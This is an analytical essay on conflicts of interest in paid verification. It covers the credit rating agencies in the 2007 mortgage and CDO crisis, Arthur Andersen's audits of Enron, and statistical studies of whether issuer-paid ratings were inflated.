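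The SEC examiners focused more on the agencies' procedures. Mortgage and CDO deals had become more numerous and complex since 2002, and some agencies had struggled to keep up. Analysts did not always record why they had departed from a model's result, and agencies monitored existing ratings less thoroughly than they assigned new ones. The SEC reported shortcomings at every firm it examined, and all the firms agreed to reforms.

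Market share also moved as rating shopping would predict. Moody's share of new CDO ratings fell from over 90% to between 60% and 70% during 2003 and 2004, and was back above 90% by the third quarter of 2005. As Witt understood it, S&P had kept old interest-rate assumptions while rates were rising, so it rated the riskier mortgage tranches higher than Moody's did. Issuers therefore used S&P for those tranches, and CDOs that held them avoided Moody's too. When S&P updated its assumptions in mid-2005, Moody's regained the business. Witt was relying on memory and press reports, and he worked for Moody's, which his account favors.

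### The downgrades

On 10 July 2007 S&P put 612 subprime tranches on watch for a downgrade, and Moody's downgraded 399 the same afternoon. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff followed what happened to the securities issued in 2006, using Moody's ratings:

| Type and original rating | Later downgraded | Missed promised principal payments |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage-backed, AAA | About 80% | Just under 10% |
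| Mortgage-backed, BBB | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| CDO, AAA | Over 90% | About 80% |
| CDO, BBB | Over 90% | Over 90% |

The last column matters more, because a downgrade is only the agency's revised opinion. By that measure, the AAA ratings on CDOs failed far more often than those on mortgage-backed securities. But the ratings on mortgage-backed securities also did badly against the agency's own benchmark. If 10% of AAA bonds lost 1% of their value each, the average loss would be 0.1%, about 60 times what Moody's allowed for the grade.

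Moody's was also slow to downgrade. By late February 2007, an index based on the cost of insuring recent BBB mortgage tranches against default had fallen from 100 to 67, which meant investors expected heavy losses. Moody's did not downgrade such tranches in large numbers until October. Of the $119 billion of mortgage-backed securities it rated after the July downgrades, 90% still received AAA.

### The agencies' defence

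The agencies argued that almost nobody had foreseen the collapse in house prices. Witt told the Commission that Moody's, "along with almost every major participant in the capital markets", had failed to grasp the size of the housing bubble before 2007. House prices eventually fell by 31% nationally. Large banks lost heavily on CDOs even though they had strong reason to be careful, and Benmelech and Dlugosz report that Citigroup alone wrote off $34 billion on CDOs of this kind.

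The agencies had warnings, some of them their own. Moody's told Congress that it had published warnings about mortgage risk since July 2003, and the Senate subcommittee quotes S&P employees who predicted in 2006 that there would be a banking crisis and that things would get "mighty ugly". These emails are less damning than they look, because investigators who search hundreds of thousands of documents after a crash will find somebody who expected it. An October 2006 report is harder to dismiss, because in it economists at Moody's Economy.com, a sister company of the rating business, used a statistical model to forecast double-digit falls in house prices in nearly 20 metropolitan areas and a probable national decline in 2007. They did not forecast a fall anywhere near 31%, so the agencies can reasonably say that the severity of the decline surprised them, but not that the decline itself did.

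The agencies also argued that nobody had shown they traded standards for fees. The SEC examiners did not find that agencies had chosen methods or models to win or keep market share, but they did find that employees responsible for winning business told the people who set the criteria about their commercial worries. The Senate later published S&P emails that weaken the agencies' defence considerably, since they show managers discussing criteria and lost deals together. The emails do not show how many bonds would have been rated lower if nobody had worried about losing deals.

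At the beginning of the crisis, however, Moody's team for commercial property loans tightened its standards even though it expected to lose business. Witt recalled that the change cut its market share from 75% to 25%. The team worked under the same payment model, so the fee did not determine every rating. But Witt added that the team could make the change only because it could point to trouble already visible in the market. During the boom, analysts had no such evidence.

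The inquiries established a motive and a mechanism for inflated ratings, but not how much of the error came from the fee. Benmelech and Dlugosz think that a main cause was reliance on models that failed to account for defaults rising together when the whole economy weakened, a mistake that an agency paid by investors could also have made. They also point out that more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, which left issuers less room to shop for a favorable rating. One way to separate the effect of the fee from modeling error is to look for deals where an agency published a more generous rating than its model supported, as the economists John Griffin and Dragon Tang later did.

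## Enron and Arthur Andersen

Auditors, like rating agencies, depend on fees from the companies they assess. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest US audit firms, had a further conflict because it helped the energy company Enron design some of its transactions and then judged whether Enron had accounted for them correctly. Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Much of the evidence about the two firms comes from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), for which staff interviewed 13 directors and reviewed more than 350 boxes of documents.

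### A hedge with no outsider behind it

Enron's energy trading required large lines of credit, which it could get cheaply only with an investment-grade rating. Its managers therefore tried to show the rating agencies steady earnings, plenty of cash and little debt, partly by moving assets into affiliated companies that Enron left out of its own accounts. By October 2000 these companies held about $27 billion of the $60 billion in assets that Enron regarded as its own.

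One such affiliate was LJM2, a partnership that Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran and partly owned. In 2000 Enron used LJM2 to set up four entities called Raptors. Enron held investments whose prices swung widely, and it wanted to avoid reporting a loss if they fell. Companies can do this legitimately with a hedge, in which another party agrees to make good the loss. A Raptor worked as follows:

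1. LJM2 put in $30 million. Enron and Andersen treated this as independent outside money, which allowed Enron to keep the Raptor out of its accounts.
2. Enron backed the Raptor with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of its own shares, contracts to buy its shares, or rights to buy shares in a related company.
3. LJM2 got its $30 million back within six months, plus about $10 million in profit.
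4. The Raptor promised to cover Enron's losses on the investments.

By the time the promise took effect, Enron's own stock was almost all that backed it. The invented figures below compare a Raptor with an ordinary hedge after an investment loses $200 million, ignoring the hedge's cost.

| | Hedge with a bank | Hedge with a Raptor |
|---|---|---|
| What the other party owes Enron | $200m | $200m |
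| What it pays with | Its own money | Enron's shares |
| Loss in Enron's accounts | None | None |
| Loss to Enron's shareholders | None | $200m |

If Enron's share price fell at the same time, the Raptor would need more shares to meet its obligation. The directors had some warning of this. When their finance committee considered the first Raptor in May 2000, Enron's corporate secretary wrote that it "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility."

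Andersen had to judge whether LJM2's money was independent and at risk, and whether a Raptor could pay what it owed. Fastow argued that Enron did not control the LJM partnerships because the other partners could remove him. According to an Andersen memo, removing him would take large majorities in two separate votes, which was "at the very upper limit of what may be acceptable". Andersen accepted the arrangement anyway. As with the CDOs, the preparer knew the test and designed a structure to pass it, but in this case the auditor helped design it.

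The Raptors kept almost $1 billion of losses out of Enron's reported results within a year, and Enron's net income for all of 2000 was $975 million. If Andersen had rejected the Raptors, Enron would have had to report those losses, which could have endangered the credit rating its trading business depended on. The hidden losses kept growing, so the longer Andersen waited to refuse, the more Enron would have had to report.

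### What Enron bought from Andersen

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Only part of this was for advice on the transactions that later caused trouble. Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on the LJM partnerships and on Chewco, another partnership run by an Enron employee, and about $1.3 million for its work on the Raptors. These figures are from the Powers Report, written by a special committee of Enron's board under William Powers. If money influenced Andersen's judgement, the fee for the Raptors probably mattered less than the rest of Enron's business.

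Andersen kept advising Enron as the investments and Enron's shares both lost value, and helped it devise new arrangements to make the Raptors look able to pay. One of these, in March 2001, committed still more Enron shares.

Andersen also did internal audit work for Enron. Internal auditors check a company's controls and records for the company itself, and the outside auditor normally assesses their work. Enron called Andersen's combined role an "integrated audit". Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor who chaired the board's audit committee, saw it as an advantage because Andersen could help get the accounting right from the start of a complicated deal. This was a reasonable argument, since a mistake is easier to fix before a deal closes. But Michael Sutton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, called the arrangement a "terrible idea", and experts at the Senate hearing objected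 that it left Andersen auditing its own work.

### The doubts inside Andersen

Andersen's staff saw many of the problems early. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, of its professional standards group, wrote to David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron account, about the plan for Fastow to run a partnership that traded with Enron. Neuhausen thought the idea was terrible from a business point of view, with "Conflicts galore". Duncan replied that he agreed and that Andersen would insist on approval by Enron's chief executive, general counsel and board.

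The board approved the plan with few questions. When the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later confronted the directors with evidence of risky accounting, all those interviewed pointed out that Andersen had given Enron a clean opinion every year. The board was relying on Andersen, which had itself used the board's approval as a safeguard.

In 1999 and 2000 Andersen put Enron in its highest category of client risk. On 5 February 2001, 14 senior partners met to decide whether to keep it as a client. According to an email written the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and the amounts Enron was keeping off its balance sheet. They also discussed profits that Enron recorded from the estimated market value of its contracts, which the email's writer called "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep Enron because Andersen appeared to have the right people and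 processes to manage the risk.

Andersen's head, Joseph Berardino, visited Enron's headquarters that February. In March, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass from his role overseeing Enron work. Bass was a senior technical partner who had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron's directors told the Senate staff that they had known nothing about the visit or the removal. Goldman Sachs had similarly persuaded Moody's managers to keep Richard Michalek, a reviewer it found inconvenient, off its CDOs.

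### The collapse and the prosecution

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, discussed the Raptors with an Andersen partner who did not work on the Enron account. By September Andersen had changed its mind about the accounting. Enron closed the Raptors and in October announced a $710 million charge against earnings. It also cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion to correct a method that Andersen had recommended but now judged to break the rules. Enron then had to add Chewco, a partnership it had improperly left out years earlier, to its accounts at a loss of $500 million. The rating agencies cut Enron's debt to below investment grade, and bankruptcy followed.

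Andersen's change of mind does not prove that it had known all along the accounting was wrong. By autumn, the fall in Enron's share price had made it much harder to argue that the Raptors could pay. But approving them had also become more dangerous for Andersen, and the evidence does not show which change mattered more.

Andersen's staff then destroyed documents. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (2002), gives a timeline. In mid-October Nancy Temple, an Andersen lawyer, reminded the Enron team of the firm's document policy, which called for disposing of drafts and other non-essential papers. Enron announced on 22 October that the SEC was making inquiries, and the next day Duncan called an urgent meeting about complying with the policy. Temple did not tell staff to stop until 9 November, after Andersen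 had received a subpoena. Andersen itself disclosed the shredding and blamed Duncan, but scores of people had taken part, and the committee's investigators had not found anyone who objected.

*Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) recounts that prosecutors charged Andersen with a single count of obstructing justice after plea negotiations with the Justice Department broke down. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. In 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

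Neither the conviction nor its reversal established whether the audits were sound, because the charge concerned only the destruction of documents. Andersen's collapse is an imperfect test of DeAngelo's argument that a large auditor has too much to lose to indulge one client, because the partners who kept Enron as a client in February 2001 had little reason to expect a criminal conviction over shredding.

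### Andersen's defence

Andersen's lawyers told the Senate staff that the firm had repeatedly warned Enron's audit committee about high-risk accounting. The documents largely support them. At a meeting in February 1999, Andersen gave the committee a page that marked each of the main accounting issues as high risk, and Duncan wrote in his notes that many of the practices "push limits". Similar briefings followed once or twice a year until 2001. But Jaedicke testified that when the committee asked how Andersen felt about the transactions, "the usual expression was one of comfort".

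Even if Andersen's warnings were clear, they went to Enron's directors, not its shareholders. Investors saw only an unqualified opinion each year, which did not show that Andersen thought Enron had barely passed.

A second defence was that Enron was doing things the accounting rules did not yet cover. That may excuse some of Andersen's judgements, but not the method behind the $1.2 billion correction, which Andersen itself later found to break existing rules. The Powers Report also called some of the partnership accounting "clearly wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

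CNNMoney's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quotes C.E. Andrews, a senior Andersen partner, dismissing the Powers Report as "Nothing more than a self-review" that shifted blame away from Enron's board. The criticism was partly fair, because one member of the Powers committee, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the board's finance committee, which approved the Raptors. But the Powers Report criticised the board too, and the Senate staff, who had no such stake, reached similar conclusions about the transactions. Andrews's objection to self-review also applies to an auditor that judges deals it helped design.

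### Was Andersen worse than its rivals?

*Andersen's Tolerance Toward Aggressive Financial Reporting* (Vermeer, 2005) notes that the press disagreed about whether Andersen was an anomaly or a sign of problems throughout the profession. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) tested this with restatements by about 1,000 large public companies from 1997 to 2001. After controlling for client size, region, industry and year, it found no evidence that Andersen's performance differed significantly from that of the other large audit firms.

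This result counts against the view that Andersen was an unusually bad firm, but it is weak evidence about whether fees made auditors more lenient. The other large firms also took fees from the companies they audited and sold consulting. If those arrangements made every firm more lenient to the same degree, comparing the firms would show no difference.

The test could also have missed a moderate difference, because restatements are uncommon. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 companies used Andersen and 10% of the other 800 restated their accounts. Nearly 15% of Andersen's clients would have had to restate theirs for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

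Data that end in 2001 also miss errors that came to light later, including any found by the new auditors that Andersen's former clients had to hire. Those auditors had no reason to defend Andersen's old decisions. PLANSPONSOR's *Corporate Restatements Up in '02* reports that audited annual restatements rose by 31% in 2002, to 183, and that Huron Consulting Group named the closure of Andersen's audit practice as one of the main influences on the figures.

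Evidence from the office that audited Enron is less favourable to Andersen. *Did Houston clients of Arthur Andersen recognize publicly available bad news* finds that the earnings of Andersen's Houston clients were slower to reflect bad news than those of Houston companies that used other large auditors. A problem in one office could easily disappear in a firm-wide average. A problem in the Houston office would also fit Reynolds and Francis's argument that a client's importance is felt at the office level, although slow reporting of bad news could have other causes, such as a different mix of companies.

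Investors seem to have suspected the Houston office too. When the shredding and the Powers Report became public, Andersen's other clients lost about 2% of their market value, and clients of the Houston office lost about twice as much, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002). But these losses reflect investors' fears and don't directly measure audit quality. Investors may also have doubted Houston's many energy companies for reasons unrelated to their auditor.

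Later evidence suggests that Andersen's problem was not simply careless staff. Researchers compared recent audits by 199 former Andersen employees, now partners at the four remaining large firms, with audits by 1,446 peers. BYU Marriott's *BYU Study* reports that the former Andersen staff appeared to do better work, and that only 0.8% of their clients later restated their accounts. They are a select group, though, because rival firms chose to hire and promote them, and watching Andersen collapse may have made them more careful.

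### Four explanations for one failure

The Enron case shows that a large auditor with a valuable reputation can approve accounts that it privately considers very risky. One case can't establish how often this happens. Nor can it establish how much the fees contributed, because Andersen's other clients also paid for their audits. At least four explanations fit the case, and each suggests a different remedy.

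**Fee dependence.** Enron was one of Andersen's largest clients, and Andersen could lose $52 million a year in fees by challenging it. When Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he said, "They would not last very long if they did that." A ban on consulting would have removed $27 million of the fees, but Andersen would still have risked losing the other $25 million unless someone other than Enron controlled the audit contract.

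**Reviewing one's own advice.** Even if Andersen had been sure of keeping Enron's fees, rejecting the Raptors would have meant admitting that it had given bad advice. The $1.2 billion error is the best evidence for this explanation, because the method was Andersen's own and went uncorrected until the autumn of 2001. This explanation doesn't require the auditors to have been dishonest, since people may judge their own side's work too kindly without realising it. Separating the adviser from the auditor would address this problem, regardless of who pays the auditor.

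Bass's removal shows that Enron could influence who carried out Andersen's internal checks. But he was removed in March 2001, after Andersen had approved all four Raptors, so his removal cannot explain those approvals. At most, it made a later correction less likely.

**Weak inspection.** No public body routinely inspected audit firms at the time, and the large firms reviewed one another. Regulators did punish failures afterward. *Did the waste management audit failures signal lower firm-wide audit quality* (2011) recounts that Andersen was already under a permanent injunction against further violations of securities law because of its audits of Waste Management's accounts for 1992 to 1996. In the inspection model described earlier, the injunction increased what Andersen would lose if caught, but not its chance of being caught.

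All four conditions were present at Enron, so their effects can't be separated using this case alone. In a single 2002 law, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audited, gave audit committees the power to hire and dismiss auditors, and created a public inspector of auditors. The law still left companies to pay for their own audits.

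## Statistical studies of credit ratings: does it matter who pays?

Enron paid Andersen and underwriters paid the rating agencies, so neither case shows what the checker would have decided if someone else had paid. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with statistical studies that compare published ratings with the output of an agency's own model, with the figures of colleagues who never dealt with the client, and with ratings from agencies that had different customers. The evidence on CDOs is the most detailed, because agencies rated them largely by model and outsiders can check what a model produces.

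### Published ratings and the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009) used one agency's records of 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The draft does not name the agency, but later work by Griffin identifies it as S&P.

An agency's model simulates defaults in the pool many times to estimate the probability of different levels of loss. Each grade has a maximum allowed chance of default. Fitch, for example, allowed a AAA tranche a 0.08% chance of default over seven years. If a pool has a 0.08% chance of losing more than 30% of its value over that period, the model supports a AAA tranche of up to 70% of the deal.

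On average, the model supported a AAA rating for 63.4% of a deal, but the agency rated 75.5% AAA. Griffin and Tang call this gap of 12.1 percentage points the adjustment. It was positive in 84% of deals, and the average AAA tranche was about a fifth larger than the model supported. The abstract of the published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), omits the 12.1 figure, but Zhou and Kumar (2012), in *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against the Credit Rating Agencies*, cite that version for an average adjustment of "more than 12 percent".

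The agency added the most AAA to the deals for which the model supported the least. In the bottom fifth of deals, the model supported 42.6% AAA and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing. Adjustments were smallest in 2003 and 2004 and grew every year until 2007, when they averaged 18.2 points.

A rating committee can have good reasons to depart from a model. The agencies mentioned the experience of the CDO's manager, outside insurance and emergency credit lines, which the model left out. But these factors explained almost none of the variation in adjustments. Griffin and Tang also had results from a separate cash-flow test for 408 deals. Deals that passed this test comfortably received smaller adjustments, although they should have received larger ones if strong deal structures justified the adjustments.

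Weak deals tended to get larger adjustments partly because of arithmetic. If underwriters wanted about 75% of each deal rated AAA regardless of the pool, and the agency agreed, the adjustment had to be largest where the model supported the smallest AAA share. This would be harmless if the committees had relevant information that the model left out, so the deals' later performance is better evidence of whether the adjustments were justified. After controlling for the type of CDO and its year of issue, an adjustment 10 points larger was associated with about 21% higher odds of a deeper downgrade by July 2009.

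However, the same agency made these downgrades. If it went back to following its model after the crash, the deals with the largest adjustments would be downgraded the most, even if the original adjustments had been sensible.

The agency also departed from its own definition of AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only its default-rate standard for AA. New deals then began to meet the AAA standard, but the agency kept using the looser one to monitor older deals. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. The looser standard added only about 2.7 points to the AAA tranche. The agency was stricter than its published standard for grades of BBB and below, but those grades made up 5% of what it rated.

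Together, the adjustments and the looser standard left the average AAA tranche with only enough protection for a BBB rating. The 2009 draft put the difference in value at $86 billion across the 916 deals.

### Two divisions of one agency

The same agency's surveillance division monitored CDOs after they were sold. It used the same model as the ratings division but did not have to win business from bankers. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang compared the two divisions' figures for 355 CDOs on which the surveillance division had reported within 180 days of the rating.

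The surveillance analysts assumed that defaults were about 15% more correlated on average. They also judged the assets to be a third of a notch worse (a notch is one rating step, such as from A to A-). With these inputs, the loss that a AAA tranche had to withstand rose from 32.5% of the pool to about 34%.

The gap also appeared in pools that were already complete when the agency rated them and in deals from before 2007, so it can't be explained entirely by pools changing over six months or by the mortgage market's rapid deterioration in 2007. The surveillance division's higher correlations also predicted later downgrades, although its lower assessment of asset quality did not. The effect was modest, with a revision of average size associated with about 9% higher odds of a deeper downgrade.

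Based on the surveillance figures, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's test for AAA. This is probably an undercount, because Griffin and Tang had to use the original cash-flow results, which may also have worsened. The agency does not seem to have acted on these failures. Its internal separation produced better figures, but investors gained little from them while the old ratings stayed in place.

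The comparison also limits how much of the ratings' failure can be blamed on the fee. About four in five of these CDOs still passed when judged by the figures of analysts who had no client to please. Removing contact with the client made the assumptions somewhat more realistic, but they were still nowhere near predicting the collapse.

### Matching a competitor's rating

If the shopping explanation is right, and agencies are honest but issuers hide bad ratings, a tranche rated AAA by two agencies should be safer than a tranche rated AAA by only one. Under the catering explanation, agencies soften their ratings to match each other, so the second rating adds little information.

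Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, used 2,790 CDOs to test whether rating shopping explains inflated ratings. Investors accepted lower yields on AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P, but those tranches defaulted more often than those rated by only one of the two. This is evidence that shopping is not the whole explanation.

For 716 CDOs with available assumptions from both agencies, the agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of correlation by 57.2%. Under a common model, these differences would have changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%. But the published ratings hardly differed. Of the tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% by value received AAA from both.

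The agencies reached agreement by adjusting the size of the AAA tranche they would allow. When Moody's method supported a larger tranche than S&P's, S&P raised its figure by about 70% of the difference. When S&P's assumptions were more generous, Moody's raised its figure by about 35% of the difference. The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but a banker who dealt with both could tell one what the other would accept.

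At both agencies, adjustments towards the competitor predicted later downgrades. If the agencies had made them because the competitor had noticed something real, the adjusted deals should have performed well. Where S&P had originally judged the assets riskier than Moody's did, S&P later downgraded the deal further than Moody's, and the reverse was also true. Yields at issuance did not reflect the adjustments or the disagreements, so investors had not corrected for them.

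Other evidence supports shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, the opposite of the result for CDOs above. Their data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades, which may explain part of the conflict. In Europe, deals from 2004 to 2006 with one rating had better ratings than deals with several, which suggests that issuers suppressed the bad ones. Shopping and catering can also reinforce each other, since an agency has a reason to cater to an issuer only if the issuer can take its business elsewhere.

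### Favours to large clients

If rating agencies cater to clients to keep their business, they should cater most to the clients who bring in the most business. Efing and Hau (2013) tested this in *Structured Debt Ratings*, using European mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities. Their data covered 1,501 deal-agency pairs between 1999 and 2011, with more than 6,600 tranche ratings.

To summarize in one number how generously an agency had rated a whole deal, they gave each tranche the extra yield above a safe rate that investors usually demanded for its rating, then averaged these yields, weighted by tranche size. Suppose a deal is 80% AAA, 15% A and 5% BBB, and investors demand an extra 0.2%, 0.6% and 1.2% for those grades. The average is 0.31%. If the agency lets the underwriter move 5% of the deal from A to AAA, the average falls to 0.29%, although the pool of loans is the same.

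Efing and Hau then measured how much business each issuer gave each agency. The amount varied between agencies and over time, so they could compare each issuer with itself. This meant that an issuer's general reputation or size could not explain the result. They also controlled for the quality of the loans, measured by the share in arrears nine months after the sale.

An increase in business of two standard deviations, roughly the step from a typical client to a very large one, lowered the average yield implied by the ratings by 0.09 percentage points, or 75%. The effect was twice as large for the riskiest tenth of deals, where an issuer gains most from a better grade. It was concentrated in the boom years of 2004 to 2006 and was not statistically significant before or after. This is close to what Bolton and colleagues' model predicts for a boom.

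Causation could also run the other way, with an issuer giving more work to an agency because that agency's methods happen to suit its deals. Favourable ratings that attracted the business would then look like a reward for it. Comparing an issuer with itself does not rule this out. Investors are badly served in either case, but a rule against favouring large clients would not stop an agency from being equally generous to everyone.

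In the United States, He, Qian and Strahan used market prices instead. As Zhou and Kumar describe the study, it covered thousands of privately sold mortgage-backed securities and counted the top 10% of issuers by market share as large. For securities issued from 2000 to 2003, prices fell about equally for large and small issuers during the crisis. For those issued from 2004 to 2006, prices fell significantly further for large issuers, even after controls for the initial rating and the yield. Investors had demanded higher yields from large issuers from the start, so they may have partly suspected that rating agencies favoured those issuers. Efing and Hau point out that investors may instead have wanted compensation for the risk of a general downturn, which ratings are not meant to measure.

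### Ratings across kinds of debt

The payment model was the same for most kinds of debt, but the income was not. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund compared Moody's ratings across types of debt from 1980 to 2010. Zhou and Kumar reproduce the percentages that defaulted:

| Initial rating | Municipal | Corporate | All structured | CDOs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.05% | 0.16% | 3.64% | 20.52% |
| AA | 0.00% | 0.34% | 20.21% | 26.76% |
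| A | 0.00% | 0.51% | 26.97% | 31.26% |

The ratings were most generous for structured debt and least generous for municipal debt. Before the crisis, the agencies also earned the most from structured debt and the least from municipal debt. According to a summary in the Review of Finance, the direction of the errors "follows the money", and structured finance brought in 2.5 times as much rating revenue as corporate bonds in 2005.

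This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nearly all the extra downgrades of structured debt came between 2007 and 2009, and before then its record was much closer to that of corporate bonds. A single collapse in house prices hit thousands of these securities together, so they are not thousands of separate tests. Structured debt was also newer and harder to rate, so agencies might have overrated it even if they had earned nothing extra from it.

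### How much an honest mistake could explain

The main rival explanation is that the agencies believed models that were wrong. A mistake in a CDO model affects every deal the agency runs through it, whereas a mistake about one company affects only that company's bonds. Zhou and Kumar give two examples of faulty models. Moody's acknowledged in May 2008 that an error in one model had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities, and an investment firm discovered in 2007 that a Fitch model was based on the assumption that house prices would always rise.

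Zhou and Kumar also show how sensitive the results are to a single input. They take 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default and nothing recovered afterwards, and allow the top tranche a 1% chance of loss:

| Correlation between defaults | Largest AAA tranche |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 0.05 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 59% |

An agency that honestly believed the correlation was 0.05 when it was 0.2 would make the AAA tranche 17 points too large. That is more than the 12-point average adjustment at S&P.

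Following the model would therefore not have spared AAA investors large losses. In the earlier example of a CDO whose assets lost two-thirds of their value, a AAA tranche covering 76% of the deal lost 56%. If the agency had limited the tranche to 63% of the deal, about the average that S&P's model supported, investors would still have lost 47%.

Commercial pressure and modelling error are not entirely separate explanations, because fees can affect a model's inputs. Emails obtained by the Senate showed S&P staff adjusting results in the mortgage model to protect market share, and the ratings division used more generous assumptions than the surveillance division, which monitored existing ratings. Modelling error alone would also not explain why large issuers did better than small ones. There is good statistical evidence that commercial pressure pushed ratings upwards, but mistakes that many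 people shared seem to account for most of the size of the crash.

Griffin is an author of much of this evidence and has a commercial interest in the subject. In a later preprint on structured finance, Griffin and Nickerson (2020) disclose that Griffin owns firms that do research and consulting on financial fraud, including bond fraud, and that both of them consult on credit ratings. His commercial interest does not make the results wrong. It is reassuring that a simple simulation in the 2009 draft, built from the agency's own average inputs, produced results that had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the agency's model.

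### When S&P began to charge issuers

The CDO studies cover agencies that issuers were already paying. Jiang and colleagues examined the effect of the payment rule itself by looking at 1974, when S&P began to charge issuers of corporate bonds. Moody's had started charging issuers four years earlier, so its ratings could serve as a benchmark. If the economy or the bonds had changed in 1974, both agencies' ratings should have moved.

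For bonds issued from 1971 until S&P began charging issuers, S&P's rating was on average lower than Moody's rating of the same bond. From then until 1978, there was no difference on average. Jiang and colleagues estimated that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, enough to cut a bond's yield by roughly 0.1 percentage points and save its issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably carried higher fees or had weaker credit, whose issuers had the most to gain.

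Bonsall studied the same switches in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) and came to a more favourable conclusion. When agencies charged issuers, their more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits. Their ratings also became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that charged investors. He attributes this to the better access to non-public information that an agency gets from a contract with the issuer.

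The two findings are compatible because one concerns leniency and the other accuracy. Suppose S&P has only public accounts and rates six bonds BBB. Three are safe and three are risky, but S&P cannot tell which. Once issuers are paying, they show S&P's analysts confidential forecasts, and S&P raises the three safe bonds to A. The average rating is now higher, and the ratings distinguish the safe bonds from the risky ones.

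Suppose S&P also raises one of the risky bonds to A because its issuer pays a large fee. There are nine ways to pair a safe bond with a risky one, and the safe bond now has the higher grade in six and the same grade in three. When all six bonds were BBB, every pair was a tie. The ratings have become more accurate even though one of them is corrupt. Researchers would correctly find inflation if they studied average ratings and improvement if they studied defaults.

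The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found does not show how much of the rise in ratings was inflation. An agency has more reason to cater to issuers that pay higher fees or have weaker credit, but confidential information may also matter most for a doubtful company, and a higher fee may pay for more work. Agreement with Moody's also does not show which agency was right before 1974. Because defaults are rare, comparisons of the agencies' accuracy can depend on a small number of failures.

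The switch raised corporate ratings by only a fifth of a category, whereas the average AAA tranche of a CDO had only enough protection for a BBB rating, three categories lower. An agency has thousands of corporate clients and can lose any one of them without much harm, but a few banks brought in much of the structured business. This difference partly answers White's objection that the payment model had worked for decades. The model may do little damage when clients are small and numerous, but much more when they are few, large and able to leave.

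### Competition from different kinds of rival

Issuers can hire a new rating agency instead of an existing one, but its ratings can also give investors another opinion. Griffin and colleagues summarise two studies of corporate bonds that found opposite effects of competition. Becker and Milbourn found that as Fitch grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P became more inflated and lower in quality. Xia found that S&P's ratings improved when it faced competition from Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, especially for companies that outsiders find hard to judge.

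The effects probably differed because Fitch had to please issuers, while Egan-Jones had to please investors. Fitch competed for the same issuers' fees, so Moody's and S&P could lose business by being strict. Issuers could not take their business to Egan-Jones in the same way, but investors could compare its ratings with S&P's and see when S&P's were higher. That would make an inflated rating riskier for S&P without giving the issuer any new bargaining power. However, Egan-Jones chooses which companies to cover. If it picks companies that investors have already started to examine closely, that scrutiny alone could improve S&P's ratings.

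Griffin and colleagues also cite studies that compare the two kinds of rating directly. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that issuer-paid ratings were less accurate and less timely, and Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that Egan-Jones's investor-paid ratings were better. These findings seem to contradict Bonsall's, but his data come from a period when a contract with the issuer may have been a much greater advantage. An agency today can learn a lot about a listed company without such a contract. The large agencies may also be slow to downgrade because their ratings determine what regulated investors can hold, and a sudden change can force those investors to sell. If so, some of the delay comes from the regulatory role of ratings and would remain if investors paid.

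Regulation can also affect a new agency's incentives before the agency is fully established. Kisgen and Strahan found that Dominion gave more optimistic ratings before the SEC recognised it in 2003. Griffin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Dominion was catering to issuers because it was new and needed clients.

### Reforms after the crisis

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let issuers keep paying for ratings but tried to make inaccurate ratings riskier for agencies. According to Zhou and Kumar, it tightened regulation, required more disclosure and sought to make agencies liable for their errors. Several courts also ruled that ratings sold privately to small groups of investors were not a matter of public concern, so agencies could not defend them as free speech. Both changes increase the agency's potential loss in the fee inequality.

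Lawsuits are still a limited check on rating agencies. An investor has to show that the agency knowingly issued a misleading rating, that relying on the rating was reasonable, and that it contributed to the loss. The statistical studies find patterns across hundreds of deals, but these don't prove what an analyst knew about a particular bond. Agencies can also argue that a large professional investor should have done its own research.

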